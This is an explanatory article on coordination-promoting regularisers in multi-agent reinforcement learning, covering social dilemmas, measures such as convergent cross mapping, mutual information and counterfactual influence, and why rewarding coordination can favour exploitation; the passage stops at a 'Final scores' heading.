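# Cooperation-promoting regularisers in multi-agent learning and their risk of exploiting partners

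## What it means to add coordination to a learning objective

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, such as a simulated robot or a player in a video game. Usually the agents learn only from the reward for the task. Some designers add a second term to the training objective that rewards agents for coordinating, in the hope that cooperation will follow. Researchers call this second term a regulariser, meaning a term that favours some kind of behaviour in addition to the task reward.

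Adding coordination to a learning objective may not produce cooperation, because measures of coordination record how strongly one agent's behaviour depends on another's, not who gains. Two agents can react closely to each other while one exploits the other or while both neglect the task.

### Agents, returns and the Markov game

The standard model of several agents learning together is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and a reward function for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the joint action (the list of every agent's action). Each agent then receives its own reward, which may depend on everyone's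 actions. In many games, an agent sees only part of the state.

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

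A common way to do this is the policy gradient. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and J(θ) is the return the agent can expect when it follows that policy. The gradient, the direction in which to move θ so that J rises fastest, is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here π is the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The second factor is the change in θ that makes action a more likely. The agent acts, observes how much return followed each action, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to high returns. In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from samples.

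The other agents do not appear in this formula, but they affect it through Q, because the return from an action depends on what they do. When a partner changes its policy, the same action in the same state may yield a higher or lower return. Each agent therefore faces an environment that keeps changing, which is one reason methods built for a single learner do worse when there are several.

The model also applies to teams of language models. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes recent work that trains such teams by treating the prompt as the observation and a whole response as a single action, with one reward for the team.

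### Shared rewards and mixed motives

In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain from a partner's loss. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. Mixed-motive games lie between these. Agents in them have separate rewards that partly align and partly conflict, which makes exploitation possible.

The simplest mixed-motive games have two players and two actions, cooperate and defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four letters for the payoffs: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, T for a player who defects against a cooperator, and S for the cooperator on the receiving end. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if in addition there is a motive to defect. That motive may be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.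 These are the payoffs Leibo and colleagues give for three standard cases:

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Both defect (P) | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Fear |

An agent exploits its partner when it raises its own return by lowering the partner's below what the partner would get under mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers its partner's from 3 to 0. In the Stag Hunt, a player who abandons a cooperator gets 3 instead of 4, so cooperation is threatened by mistrust rather than the prospect of profit. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restates the same conditions for unequal players, with separate payoffs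 for each, and requires them to hold for both.

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation in Markov games as a property of whole policies rather than of single actions, and as a matter of degree. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. A hit earns no reward, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. An agent has to keep track of its rival to hit it, so the actions of aggressive pairs may well have been more dependent on each other than those of pairs who picked apples at opposite ends of the map, though Leibo and colleagues did not measure this.

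### Coordination, cooperation and exploitation

Authors use "coordination" and "cooperation" loosely. *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks* (Fernandez, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) defines coordination as the ability to align actions with a partner's, and cooperation as the ability to work together towards a shared objective. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) describes coordination more broadly, as one agent's behaviour being informed by another's. This broader sense is more useful for discussing training terms because it is close to what the measures compute. Here, coordination means statistical or causal dependence between agents' behaviour, whoever benefits from it. Cooperation means behaviour that makes the agents jointly better off, including when each could gain by acting selfishly.

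Fernandez and colleagues give the example of two people moving a heavy piece of furniture. They can move it if both lift at the same moment, but a person who lifts alone may get hurt, which is worse than if neither had tried. Lifting together is coordination, and it is also cooperation because both want the furniture moved. Now suppose that the person at the back matches every step and turn of the person in front, but holds the back end a little high so that most of the weight shifts forward. The two are still as closely coordinated, and the timing of their steps is the same, but the person at the back is now exploiting the person in front.

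### Why designers add a term at all

Amato puts the basic difficulty as a question: "If agents never experience good behavior, how can they learn about it?" A learner can reinforce only what it has tried, and the number of joint actions to try grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the football simulator that Roy and colleagues used, each player has 21 actions, so two players have 441 joint actions at every step and three have 9,261.

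Agents can learn the wrong action by chance even in tiny games. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) considers two agents with two actions each, where the best outcome needs both to pick action A. If both choose at random, each of the four combinations appears once on average in four tries, but (A, A) never appears in about 32 per cent of such batches. The agents may then see no reward for A and learn to avoid it, although the true gradient points towards it. When the researchers corrected the sampling so that the joint actions appeared in the right proportions, more training runs reached an optimal joint policy.

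A penalty for failed attempts makes coordination harder to learn. Fernandez and colleagues built a pursuit game in which two predators next to a prey must choose "capture" in the same step. The team gains 10 points for a success and loses 2 for a lone attempt. If one predator is still choosing at random among its six actions, it joins in one time out of six, so its partner's attempt is worth an average of 10 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 0 points. If the first predator attempts a capture less often than that, its partner does better never to attempt one, which steers the pair towards a safe but mediocre behaviour instead of the best joint one.

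Adding a term to the objective can help agents coordinate. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) reports a task in which five simulated rovers had to observe a single point of interest together. When each rover received a bonus for varying its own movement, the rovers clustered in the same regions and never made the observation. A bonus for what each rover uniquely added to the team's exploration led them to spread out and then earn high reward.

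### The chain game

Roy and colleagues used a small game to argue for coordination itself. Two agents act as the two wheels of a vehicle on a chain of L positions, and the game ends when the vehicle reaches the terminal position. Each agent chooses left or right, and the vehicle moves only if both choose the same direction. Both agents lose one point per step, so the aim is to finish quickly.

They compared this with a version in which the second agent chooses between "agree" and "disagree", and a fixed module converts that choice into a direction based on what the first agent picked. Every pair of directions remains possible, but the second agent gets a steadier signal from its own experience. In the original game, "left" sometimes moves the vehicle and sometimes does nothing, depending on a partner who is also still learning. In the modified game, "disagree" always leaves the vehicle still,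 whatever the partner does. Once the second agent has settled on "agree", the first agent is in effect driving alone.

Both versions used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Roy and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs and found that the agents with the module learned much faster.

The result is limited because the designers knew in advance which kind of coordination the task needed and built it in by hand. The game is also fully cooperative, so neither agent could gain from exploiting the other. The result gives good reason to think that the right coordination speeds up learning, but it doesn't show whether agents will find that coordination when a designer rewards them for coordinating in general.

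### The general objective

To pay agents for coordination, a designer needs a number for it. Call this number C, the coordination measure. Agent i then learns to maximise

$$J_i^{\text{total}} = J_i + \lambda\, C$$

where J_i is its expected task return and λ is the coordination weight. The weight works as an exchange rate. At λ = 2, an agent comes out ahead whenever it gives up less than two points of return for one more unit of C. At λ = 0 the objective is task return alone.

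Published methods follow this pattern with variations. Roy and colleagues add two separately weighted terms, one for how well an agent predicts its teammates' actions and one for how well they can predict its own. Amato describes EITI, which adds a curiosity bonus to the task value, along with a weighted measure of how much one agent's state and action reveal about what happens to the other agent.

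If the rewards are separate, the sum omits the partner's return, because J_i counts only what agent i earns and C measures only dependence. The objective therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer a coordinated pattern that is good for both agents over one that is good only for itself.

Even with shared rewards, the coordination term can favour worse behaviour. In the chain game, for example, let C be the mutual information between the two agents' actions at each step, which measures how many bits one agent's action reveals, on average, about the other's. The best team drives straight for the end. Its agents' actions never vary, so neither reveals anything about the other and C is zero. If the first agent instead chooses at random and the second always does the opposite, each action reveals the other completely and C is one bit, the highest value possible with two actions, but the vehicle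 never moves. If the designer adds λC to the reward at every step, any λ above 1 makes the stalled team score higher than the team that finishes. Roy and colleagues did not use this measure or run this test, though they warn that agents "could be coordinated in an unproductive manner".

### The 2018 proposal

Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, stated the idea early and explicitly in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*. They wrote the paper for a symposium on learning systems that must withstand adversaries, and started from a puzzle from their own laboratory.

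In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) set three slow predators to chase a faster prey. Predators trained with a leading multi-agent algorithm averaged 13.70 on a log-scaled reward. Hand-coded predators that simply ran at the prey averaged 1.85, and hand-coded predators joined by simulated springs averaged 4.29. The spring-linked predators strongly influenced one another, but the trained predators showed hardly more influence on one another than the simple chasers, which could not coordinate at all.

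The three researchers concluded that coordination will not reliably emerge from task reward and that designers should make it a direct objective of learning. But in the same results, the team with the best scores showed almost no measured coordination, so coordination may not have been needed to score well. The results don't settle this, because the spring-linked predators were crude, and a team that had learned to coordinate might have beaten all the others.

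The proposal measures coordination with convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology for detecting whether one series of events drives another. It names two places where a designer can add C. In the reward route, the designer adds C to the reward, so that agents learn to seek it over time as they seek task reward. In the loss route, the designer adds C to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that back-propagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter of a network, acts on it directly. The proposal mentions both routes in a single sentence without comparing them, and it gives no formula for the combined objective and no value for the weight.

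Barton and colleagues sketch an experiment with three identical predators and one prey in a bounded two-dimensional space. The experimenter would set a desired coordination threshold, and agents would learn to coordinate up to that level with their "partners and/or adversaries", so coordination here does not imply goodwill. The researchers predicted that a minimal threshold would produce agents that do well at the task at a partner's expense, and that a maximal one would probably produce complicated oscillations between the agents' actions that ignore the task. They guessed that effective coordination lies somewhere between the two. They did not test these predictions, and the paper reports no experiments.

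Their hopes for work with people are also untested. They argued that an agent that finds a human hard to model may settle for a selfish policy that avoids coordinating, and that a built-in drive to coordinate would leave it only policies "well integrated with the actions of their partners", a description that also fits the policy of the person at the back of the sofa.

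## How coordination between agents is measured

To reward coordination, designers first have to compute a number, C, from the agents' behaviour. Researchers mostly use one of four measures, none of which includes the agents' rewards in its formula. Convergent cross mapping tests whether one agent's movements can be reconstructed from another's. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one agent's action reveals about another's. Counterfactual influence compares what a partner does with what it would have done if the agent had acted differently. Predictability measures how well one agent can forecast another's actions.

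### Convergent cross mapping

Ecologists often have long records of two populations but no way to experiment on them. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) proposed convergent cross mapping (CCM) for such cases.

The method works because a cause leaves traces in its effect. Weather affects fish numbers, so an analyst with a long record of fish numbers can use it to estimate past weather. The reverse estimate fails because fish do not affect the weather. If X drives Y, then, the analyst uses the history of Y to recover X. The direction is easy to confuse because the better-known Granger test does the opposite, checking whether past values of the cause help to predict the effect.

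To test whether X drives Y, the analyst works through five steps:

1. Describe each moment t by a list of E values of Y, spaced τ steps apart: **y**(t) = [Y(t), Y(t − τ), …, Y(t − (E − 1)τ)]. This is the embedding. Each list is a point in a space of E dimensions, and a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, in a deterministic system and with E large enough, the points preserve the shape traced by the whole system's states.
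2. Find the E + 1 points closest to **y**(t). These are the moments when Y's recent history looked most like its history at t.
3. Look up the value of X at each of those moments and average them, giving closer points more weight. The result is an estimate of X(t).
4. Do this for many moments and calculate the correlation ρ between the estimates and the true values of X.
5. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of data. If X drives Y, the neighbours get closer and ρ rises towards a limit. This is the convergence in the method's name.

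Swapping X and Y tests the other direction. *Parallelizing Convergent Cross Mapping Using Apache Spark* (Pu, Duan and Osgood, 2019) gives the example of hares and lynx, where a steep fall in lynx numbers indicates that hares had become too scarce to feed them. For learning agents, the two series are usually positions or actions. Barton and colleagues proposed using the accuracy of the estimates as C.

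Sugihara and colleagues warn that if X drives Y very strongly, Y does little more than track X, and an analyst can recover each from the other. The test then indicates influence in both directions when it runs in only one. The person at the back of the sofa who matches every step of the person in front would look like a leader as well as a follower. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) addressed this by adding time lags. Because X takes time to affect Y, the present state of Y should give the best estimates for past values of X, not for future ones.

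### The predator-prey study

The puzzle behind the 2018 proposal came from a pursuit experiment that measured coordination with convergent cross mapping (CCM). *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) gave the prey 33 per cent greater acceleration and a 25 per cent higher top speed than the predators, so a lone predator would struggle to catch it. All three predators received the same reward whenever any of them touched the prey, which made the game fully cooperative among them.

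The experiment compared three kinds of predator. Chasers ran straight at the prey. Spring predators did the same, but simulated springs also pulled them towards set positions and speeds relative to their partners. The third kind learned through MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that gives each agent's return estimator access to every agent's state and actions during training. The prey learned with MADDPG in all three conditions. Training ran for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. The researchers then switched learning off and recorded 10 test episodes of 2,000 steps for each condition.

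Because all the predators follow the same prey, their paths look linked even if each ignores the others. To control for this confound, the researchers replaced one predator's movement at test time with that of a double pendulum, which swung about without pursuing the prey. If the remaining predators were responding to their partner, traces of the pendulum's motion should appear in their paths.

| Predators | Mean reward (log-scaled) | Standard deviation | Influence of the replaced predator on the others |
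|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| MADDPG | 13.70 | 2.57 | Barely above Chaser |

The best hunters thus showed almost no measured coordination. The size of their lead is unclear, though this does not affect the ranking. Barton and colleagues describe it as roughly an order of magnitude, but on a natural-log scale the difference between 13.70 and 4.29 would be a factor of about 12,000.

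The low CCM score is only weak evidence that the trained predators did not coordinate. They had learned alongside partners that hunted, but this partner swung like a pendulum, which was no help in hunting. Predators that coordinated well with a real hunter might reasonably have ignored it. The Spring condition was almost certain to score highly because the springs pull on a predator however its partner moves.

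Even after the replacement, the pendulum can affect the other predators indirectly, because the prey may dodge it and the other predators then follow the prey. The Chasers' score suggests that this effect was weak, since they followed the prey more strictly than any other agents and still scored about zero.

### Problems with CCM as a training signal

CCM needs long records, of around 1,000 data points according to Pu and colleagues. The test episodes in the predator-prey study were long enough, but its training episodes, at 25 steps, were far too short. Joining 40 of them end to end would not give one continuous record, because each began from random positions. Roy and colleagues reject CCM because many learning algorithms update from single steps, and a measure that needs a long series can't give them a value at each step.

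Another difficulty is that the theory behind CCM assumes a deterministic system, while learning agents choose some actions at random to explore. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou et al., 2018) identifies the loss of accuracy under random effects as the method's main limitation.

The evidence conflicts on whether convergent cross mapping (CCM) can separate real interaction from the effects of a shared cause. Sugihara and colleagues intended it to do so, and it succeeded in their simulated fishery, where two species responded to the same environment without affecting each other. It did worse in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* (Cobey and Baskerville, 2016), which simulated two strains of a disease with seasonal transmission and gave the method 1,000 years of monthly data.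 When one strain had no effect on the other, the original convergence test wrongly found an effect every time. A test based on time lags produced fewer false positives, but it missed some weak interactions and some in noisy systems.

Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026), in *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, ran a similar trial with simulated influenza and respiratory syncytial virus, which peak in the same season. CCM detected 72.1 per cent of the real interactions, but it also reported an interaction in about two-thirds of the datasets that had none. Its estimates bore little or no relation to the true strength of the interaction, which would be a serious fault in a regulariser because it rewards agents according to the size of C. The error rates may differ in a pursuit game, but two predators chasing one prey also share a strong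 common driver, as the two viruses do with the season.

Learning adds another problem because agents change their policies while data are being collected. Cobey and Baskerville tested a mild version of this problem by letting one strain's transmission rate drift from 0.30 to 0.32 over a century. In 100 simulations, the lag-based test made at most 12 misses and 1 false alarm when the rate was fixed at either value, but 29 misses and 44 false alarms when it drifted.

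### Mutual information between actions

Mutual information needs no embedding and no assumption that the system is deterministic. The inputs are the actions of two agents, i and j, over many steps. The output is a number of bits:

$$I(A^i;A^j)=\sum_{a^i,a^j}p(a^i,a^j)\log_2\frac{p(a^i,a^j)}{p(a^i)\,p(a^j)}=H(A^j)-H(A^j\mid A^i)$$

The fraction compares how often two actions occur together with how often they would if the agents acted independently. On the right, H is entropy, the average uncertainty about an action. It is one bit for a fair coin and zero for an action that never varies. Mutual information is therefore how much seeing agent i's action reduces uncertainty about agent j's.

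The mutual information between two agents' actions is zero only if the actions are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions. In a game with 21 actions per player, the maximum is about 4.4 bits. Because mutual information is symmetric, it cannot show which agent is influencing the other.

A shared cause raises mutual information just as it raises a CCM score. Two drivers who stop at the same red light act alike without responding to each other. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) tried to detect coordination from the moves of pairs of simulated predators on a grid. The mutual information rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation, even when neither responded to the other.

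A trivial programming choice, how predators broke ties between equally good moves, had a similar effect. Some took the move listed first, which was to the right, while others chose at random. The predators with the fixed rule showed more dependence in all 12 combinations of learning method and physical setting on the larger grid, but they met none of the researchers' other tests of coordination.

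*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) warns that small samples also bias estimates of coordination upwards, which can produce spurious findings. For example, two simulated footballers have 441 possible joint actions, so a few hundred steps leave many pairs of actions unseen, and chance coincidences among the rest look like dependence.

To correct for shared causes, researchers usually condition on the state, measuring how much one agent's action reveals about another's once the state is known. But Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if two agents see the same full state and choose separately, their actions are independent given that state, so this measure is zero however well they work together. Kim and colleagues get a positive value by giving both agents a shared random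 input that is not part of the state.

Researchers can also condition measures of coordination on what each agent has seen so far. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) use one measure for the link between two agents' actions at the same step, given their current observations. Another, directed action information, measures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of its partner's next action when the partner's own past is already known. Across 37 standard test scenarios, the two measures often disagreed, and coordination frequently consisted of same-step links rather than influence over time. The designer's choice of measure therefore determines which kind of coordination is rewarded.

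Measures of influence over time can give false positives during training. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy, which, like directed action information, measures how much one agent's past adds to a prediction of another's next action. They paired agents from separate training runs, so neither could have influenced the other. A standard significance test should have given false positives for about 5 per cent of these pairs, but it gave them for 100 per cent in a social dilemma and 99.95 per cent in a coordination game.

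The false alarms arose because each agent explored a lot at first and less later, as is common in training, so all the agents' actions drifted over time. The test compares the real data with shuffled copies, and shuffling removes this drift, so the real series look linked even when they are not. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced the false alarm rate to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, but it was still 9.80 per cent in a version of the social dilemma with four learners.

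A coordination term calculates C during training, when this drift is present. But it uses the size of the estimate rather than a yes-or-no test for a link, so a false link that is easy to detect can still be too small to affect learning much.

### Counterfactual influence

An agent in a simulation can work out what its partner would have done under different circumstances, provided it has access to the partner's policy. Jaques and colleagues base their measure on this. Suppose that agent i acts first and agent j sees the action before choosing its own. The influence of i on j at that step is

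$$c^i=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j\mid a^i,s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^i}p(a^j\mid\tilde a^i,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^i\mid s^j)\Big]$$

The left side of the bracket gives the probabilities of j's actions given the action i took, where s^j is what j observes. The right side averages those probabilities over every action i could have taken, weighted by how likely i was to take each one. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. If there are several partners, the agent adds up its influence on each.

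Suppose an agent chooses left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4, and its partner always does the opposite. Averaged over the agent's choices, the partner goes right with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/4. When the agent chooses left, the partner is certain to go right, so the influence is log₂(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.42 bits. When the agent chooses right, the partner is certain to go left, so the influence is log₂(1 ÷ 0.25), or 2 bits. The average influence is 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

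Jaques and colleagues prove that, on average, counterfactual influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions given the state. The counterfactual form gives a value for every step, which makes it much easier to use in training than CCM.

It also deals with shared causes more directly. The calculation changes only agent i's action and keeps the partner's observations and internal memory fixed, so a prey that both agents are watching cannot by itself be counted as influence. This works only if the calculation includes everything else that affects the partner's choice, which the designer can store in a simulation.

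The basic version requires the partner's actual policy, which rules out human partners, and influence can run only from agents that act first to agents that act second. Jaques and colleagues removed both restrictions by having each agent learn a model of the others and use it to estimate how an action affects their next step. Errors in that model become errors in C, and effects that take longer than one step to appear are still not counted.

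Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing each other, but acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". For example, in Leibo and colleagues' apple-collecting game, an agent that makes its rival move out of the line of fire has changed the rival's action, and the influence formula counts that change like any other.

### Predictability

People who work well together can often tell what the other is about to do. Roy and colleagues turn this into a measure by giving each agent an extra output that forecasts its teammates' actions from its own observations. If actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle, C is minus the average squared difference between forecast and action. If actions are discrete, C is minus the divergence between the partner's true action probabilities and the forecast:

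$$C^{i,j}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid o^j)\;\big\|\;\hat\pi^{\,i,j}(\cdot\mid o^i)\big)\Big]$$

Here π^j is the partner's policy, π̂^{i,j} is agent i's forecast of it, and o^i and o^j are the two agents' observations. A perfect forecast gets the maximum score, zero. If the partner goes left 90 per cent of the time and the forecast is 50–50, the score is −0.53 bits. Roy and colleagues add this measure directly to the training loss.

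Predictability takes little computation and can be measured at every step, but agents can score well without responding to each other. An agent that always goes left is perfectly predictable, whatever its partner does. In the discrete version, even an agent that tosses a fair coin can get the top score, because the forecast only has to match the probabilities. Useful surprises also lower the score. If a scout spots danger behind a hill and suddenly turns back, a teammate who cannot see the danger could not have forecast the turn.

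Kim and colleagues show how predictability fits into mutual information. If q is any forecast of agent j's action based on agent i's action and the state, then

$$I(A^i;A^j\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A^j\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a^j\mid a^i,s)\big]$$

The last term measures predictability, and the entropy term favours variety. An agent maximising mutual information must vary its actions while keeping them easy to predict from its partner's actions, whereas an agent maximising predictability alone can repeat a single action. The two measures therefore favour different behaviour from the same pair of agents, as a repeated game shows.

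### A worked example: the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma many times. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows the average payoff per step for several patterns of play. It also shows the mutual information between the players' actions, calculated with each step as an independent sample.

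| Pattern of play | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 always defects, player 2 always cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cooperate on half the steps and both defect on the rest | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| They take equal turns to defect while the other cooperates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
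| Player 1 defects on three steps in four, player 2 on the fourth | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Player 2 defects on three steps in four, player 1 on the fourth | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.81 |

The formula gives 0.81 for the 3:1 pattern. The combination "player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates" has a probability of 3/4, and so does each of those actions separately. The other combination has a probability of 1/4, as does each of its actions. The sum is ¾ log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.5625) + ¼ log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.0625) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81.

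Constant cooperation gives the highest joint payoff but has zero mutual information, the same as constant defection and permanent exploitation. The 3:1 pattern scores far higher, although it is exploitation by the definition used here, since one player gains 0.75 over mutual cooperation while the other loses 1.75. Mutual information depends only on how often the actions occur together, so it does not show which player gains, and swapping the players' roles leaves the score unchanged. A rule requiring at least half a bit of mutual information would exclude constant cooperation and allow the 3:1 pattern.

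Predictability ranks the patterns differently but also fails to distinguish fair ones from unfair ones. A player who remembers the last few steps can forecast all of these patterns perfectly if the changes follow a fixed cycle, so they all get the top score.

Conditioning on history can lower the mutual information between the players' actions. With equal turns, the last step determines the next one, so one player's action gives no new information about the other's, and the score falls from 1 bit to 0. If the 3:1 pattern repeats in a fixed cycle of four steps, the score falls from 0.81 bits to 0.69 given the last step, 0.50 given the last two, and 0 given the last three. With three steps of history, cooperation, defection and exploitation therefore all score 0.

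The result is different if the players base their actions on a shared random signal, such as a coin flip that both can see. Past steps do not help predict the flip, so conditioning on history leaves the scores at 1 and 0.81 bits. Conditioning on the flip itself, as part of the state, reduces both scores to zero. Conditioning never distinguishes the player who gains from the player who loses.

Conditioning can also hide a real causal link. Two players who each copy the other's previous move, with one starting on "cooperate" and the other on "defect", will take turns cooperating forever. Two players who ignore each other and follow a clock can produce an identical record. No statistic calculated from the records alone can distinguish the two pairs, but an experiment can. If someone forces player 1 to cooperate once when it was about to defect, the copying players will both cooperate from then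 on, whereas the clock-followers will return to taking turns.

Counterfactual influence is designed to detect differences like the one between copying players and clock-followers, but the formula from Jaques and colleagues would miss it here. The formula weights each action by how likely the agent was to take it, so when a player follows a fixed rule, the alternatives get zero weight. The partner's average response then equals its actual response, which makes the influence zero. If both actions were weighted equally, the copying players would score one bit per step and the clock-followers zero.

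Because single measures mislead in these ways, some researchers use several and tie them to results in the task. *Coordination Matters* (2026) separately measures interference between agents, completion of shared tasks, division of labour and wasted effort. Atif and colleagues count a pair of predators as coordinated only if they capture more together than each would with a random partner, and also catch prey together or flank it more often than random predators do. Tests of this kind suit teams with a shared goal. In a mixed-motive game, players' payoffs must also be compared separately, because the team total doesn't show exploitation. Equal turns and the 3:1 pattern, for example, both earn the two players a combined 5 points per step.

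## Putting coordination into the reward

In the reward route, the designer pays agents for coordinating in the same points that they earn for the task. Each step of training then has five parts:

1. The agents act, and the game gives each one its task reward, e.
2. The training program computes the coordination measure, c, for that step.
3. The program adds the two to get the agent's total reward, r = e + λc.
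4. The agent uses r to update its value function, which estimates how much reward it will collect from each situation onwards.
5. The agent shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward than the value function had predicted.

Because of the value function, a reward for coordinating also reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible. Suppose an agent heads to a place where its partner can see it and receives one unit of C there ten steps later. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, that unit is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, at the start. The agent can therefore learn to make the trip even though the trip itself brings no reward. The program needs only the value of C at each step, not how C would change with the policy's parameters.

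The main example is the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. It pays an agent for its counterfactual influence on its partners' actions.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two mixed-motive games. In both, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. An agent can also fire a beam, but it loses 1 point each time it fires, and any agent the beam hits loses 50 points.

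In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, which earns them no reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) explains that the cleaning beam has a short range, so agents must leave the orchard to use it. Those who stay behind can eat the apples that the cleaners made possible.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Each agent gains by picking fast, but if all of them do so, the group ends up with fewer apples.

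An agent in either game can usually earn more by defecting, but everyone, including exploited cooperators, earns more as more agents cooperate.

Each agent learned from images with its own neural network, using A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm. For each method, Jaques and colleagues searched at random for good training settings and reported results for the best settings over 5 random seeds. They raised the weight on influence gradually, over 20 to 350 million steps, which sometimes delayed the gains. They mainly measured collective reward, the total for all five agents.

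### Influence through actions

In the first experiment, only some agents, the influencers, could earn the influence reward, and they acted before the others at each step.

One baseline used ordinary A3C agents. In the other, agents could see what others did, even outside their normal field of view, but received no influence reward. This second baseline controlled for the benefit of seeing others' actions. Seeing them did help, but the agents with the influence reward eventually earned significantly more in both games. In Harvest, neither baseline learned much.

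Jaques and colleagues then examined how high-scoring agents behaved. In one Cleanup run, a single agent received the influence reward. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple, so its movement became a signal. When it set off towards an apple that a nearby agent could not see, that agent could infer that the apple was there and change its plans. Another agent was cleaning the river, out of sight of the orchard. When the influencer turned away from the orchard, that agent could infer that no apples had grown.

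The reward encourages such signals because an agent's actions affect others more when they carry information that the others lack and can use. Random movement gives others little to respond to. However, the best setting in Cleanup also rewarded agents for being influenced, so some of their responsiveness may have come from this extra reward rather than from the usefulness of the signals.

### Influence through messages

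In the second experiment, every agent also sent a symbol at each step, and all the others saw it at the next step. Self-interested agents usually don't learn to use such a channel, because the symbols have no meaning at first and sending them carries no penalty.

Each agent had one policy for acting and another for sending symbols. The acting policy learned only from task reward, while the message policy could also earn a reward for changing what other agents did. In the baseline, both policies learned only from task reward.

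The agents with the influence reward learned faster and had significantly higher collective reward for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the message policy on the influence reward alone, with no task reward.

These agents also used their symbols more consistently to mark their own actions. At moments of above-average influence, one agent's symbol was quite informative about another's next action, but these moments made up less than 10 per cent of steps. Baseline agents showed almost no sign of coordinating through messages. Agents that were influenced by messages more often also tended to receive more reward.

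### Influence calculated from a learned model

In the third experiment, each agent learned a model that predicted the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the game. Each agent used its model to calculate its influence on the others.

Predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight, so an agent earned the reward only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together, but consider it reasonable because people also seek company.

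The baseline had the same prediction network but no influence reward, to separate the benefit of learning to predict others from the benefit of being rewarded for influencing them. Learning to predict others improved performance over ordinary A3C, and adding the influence reward consistently improved it further.

### Final scores

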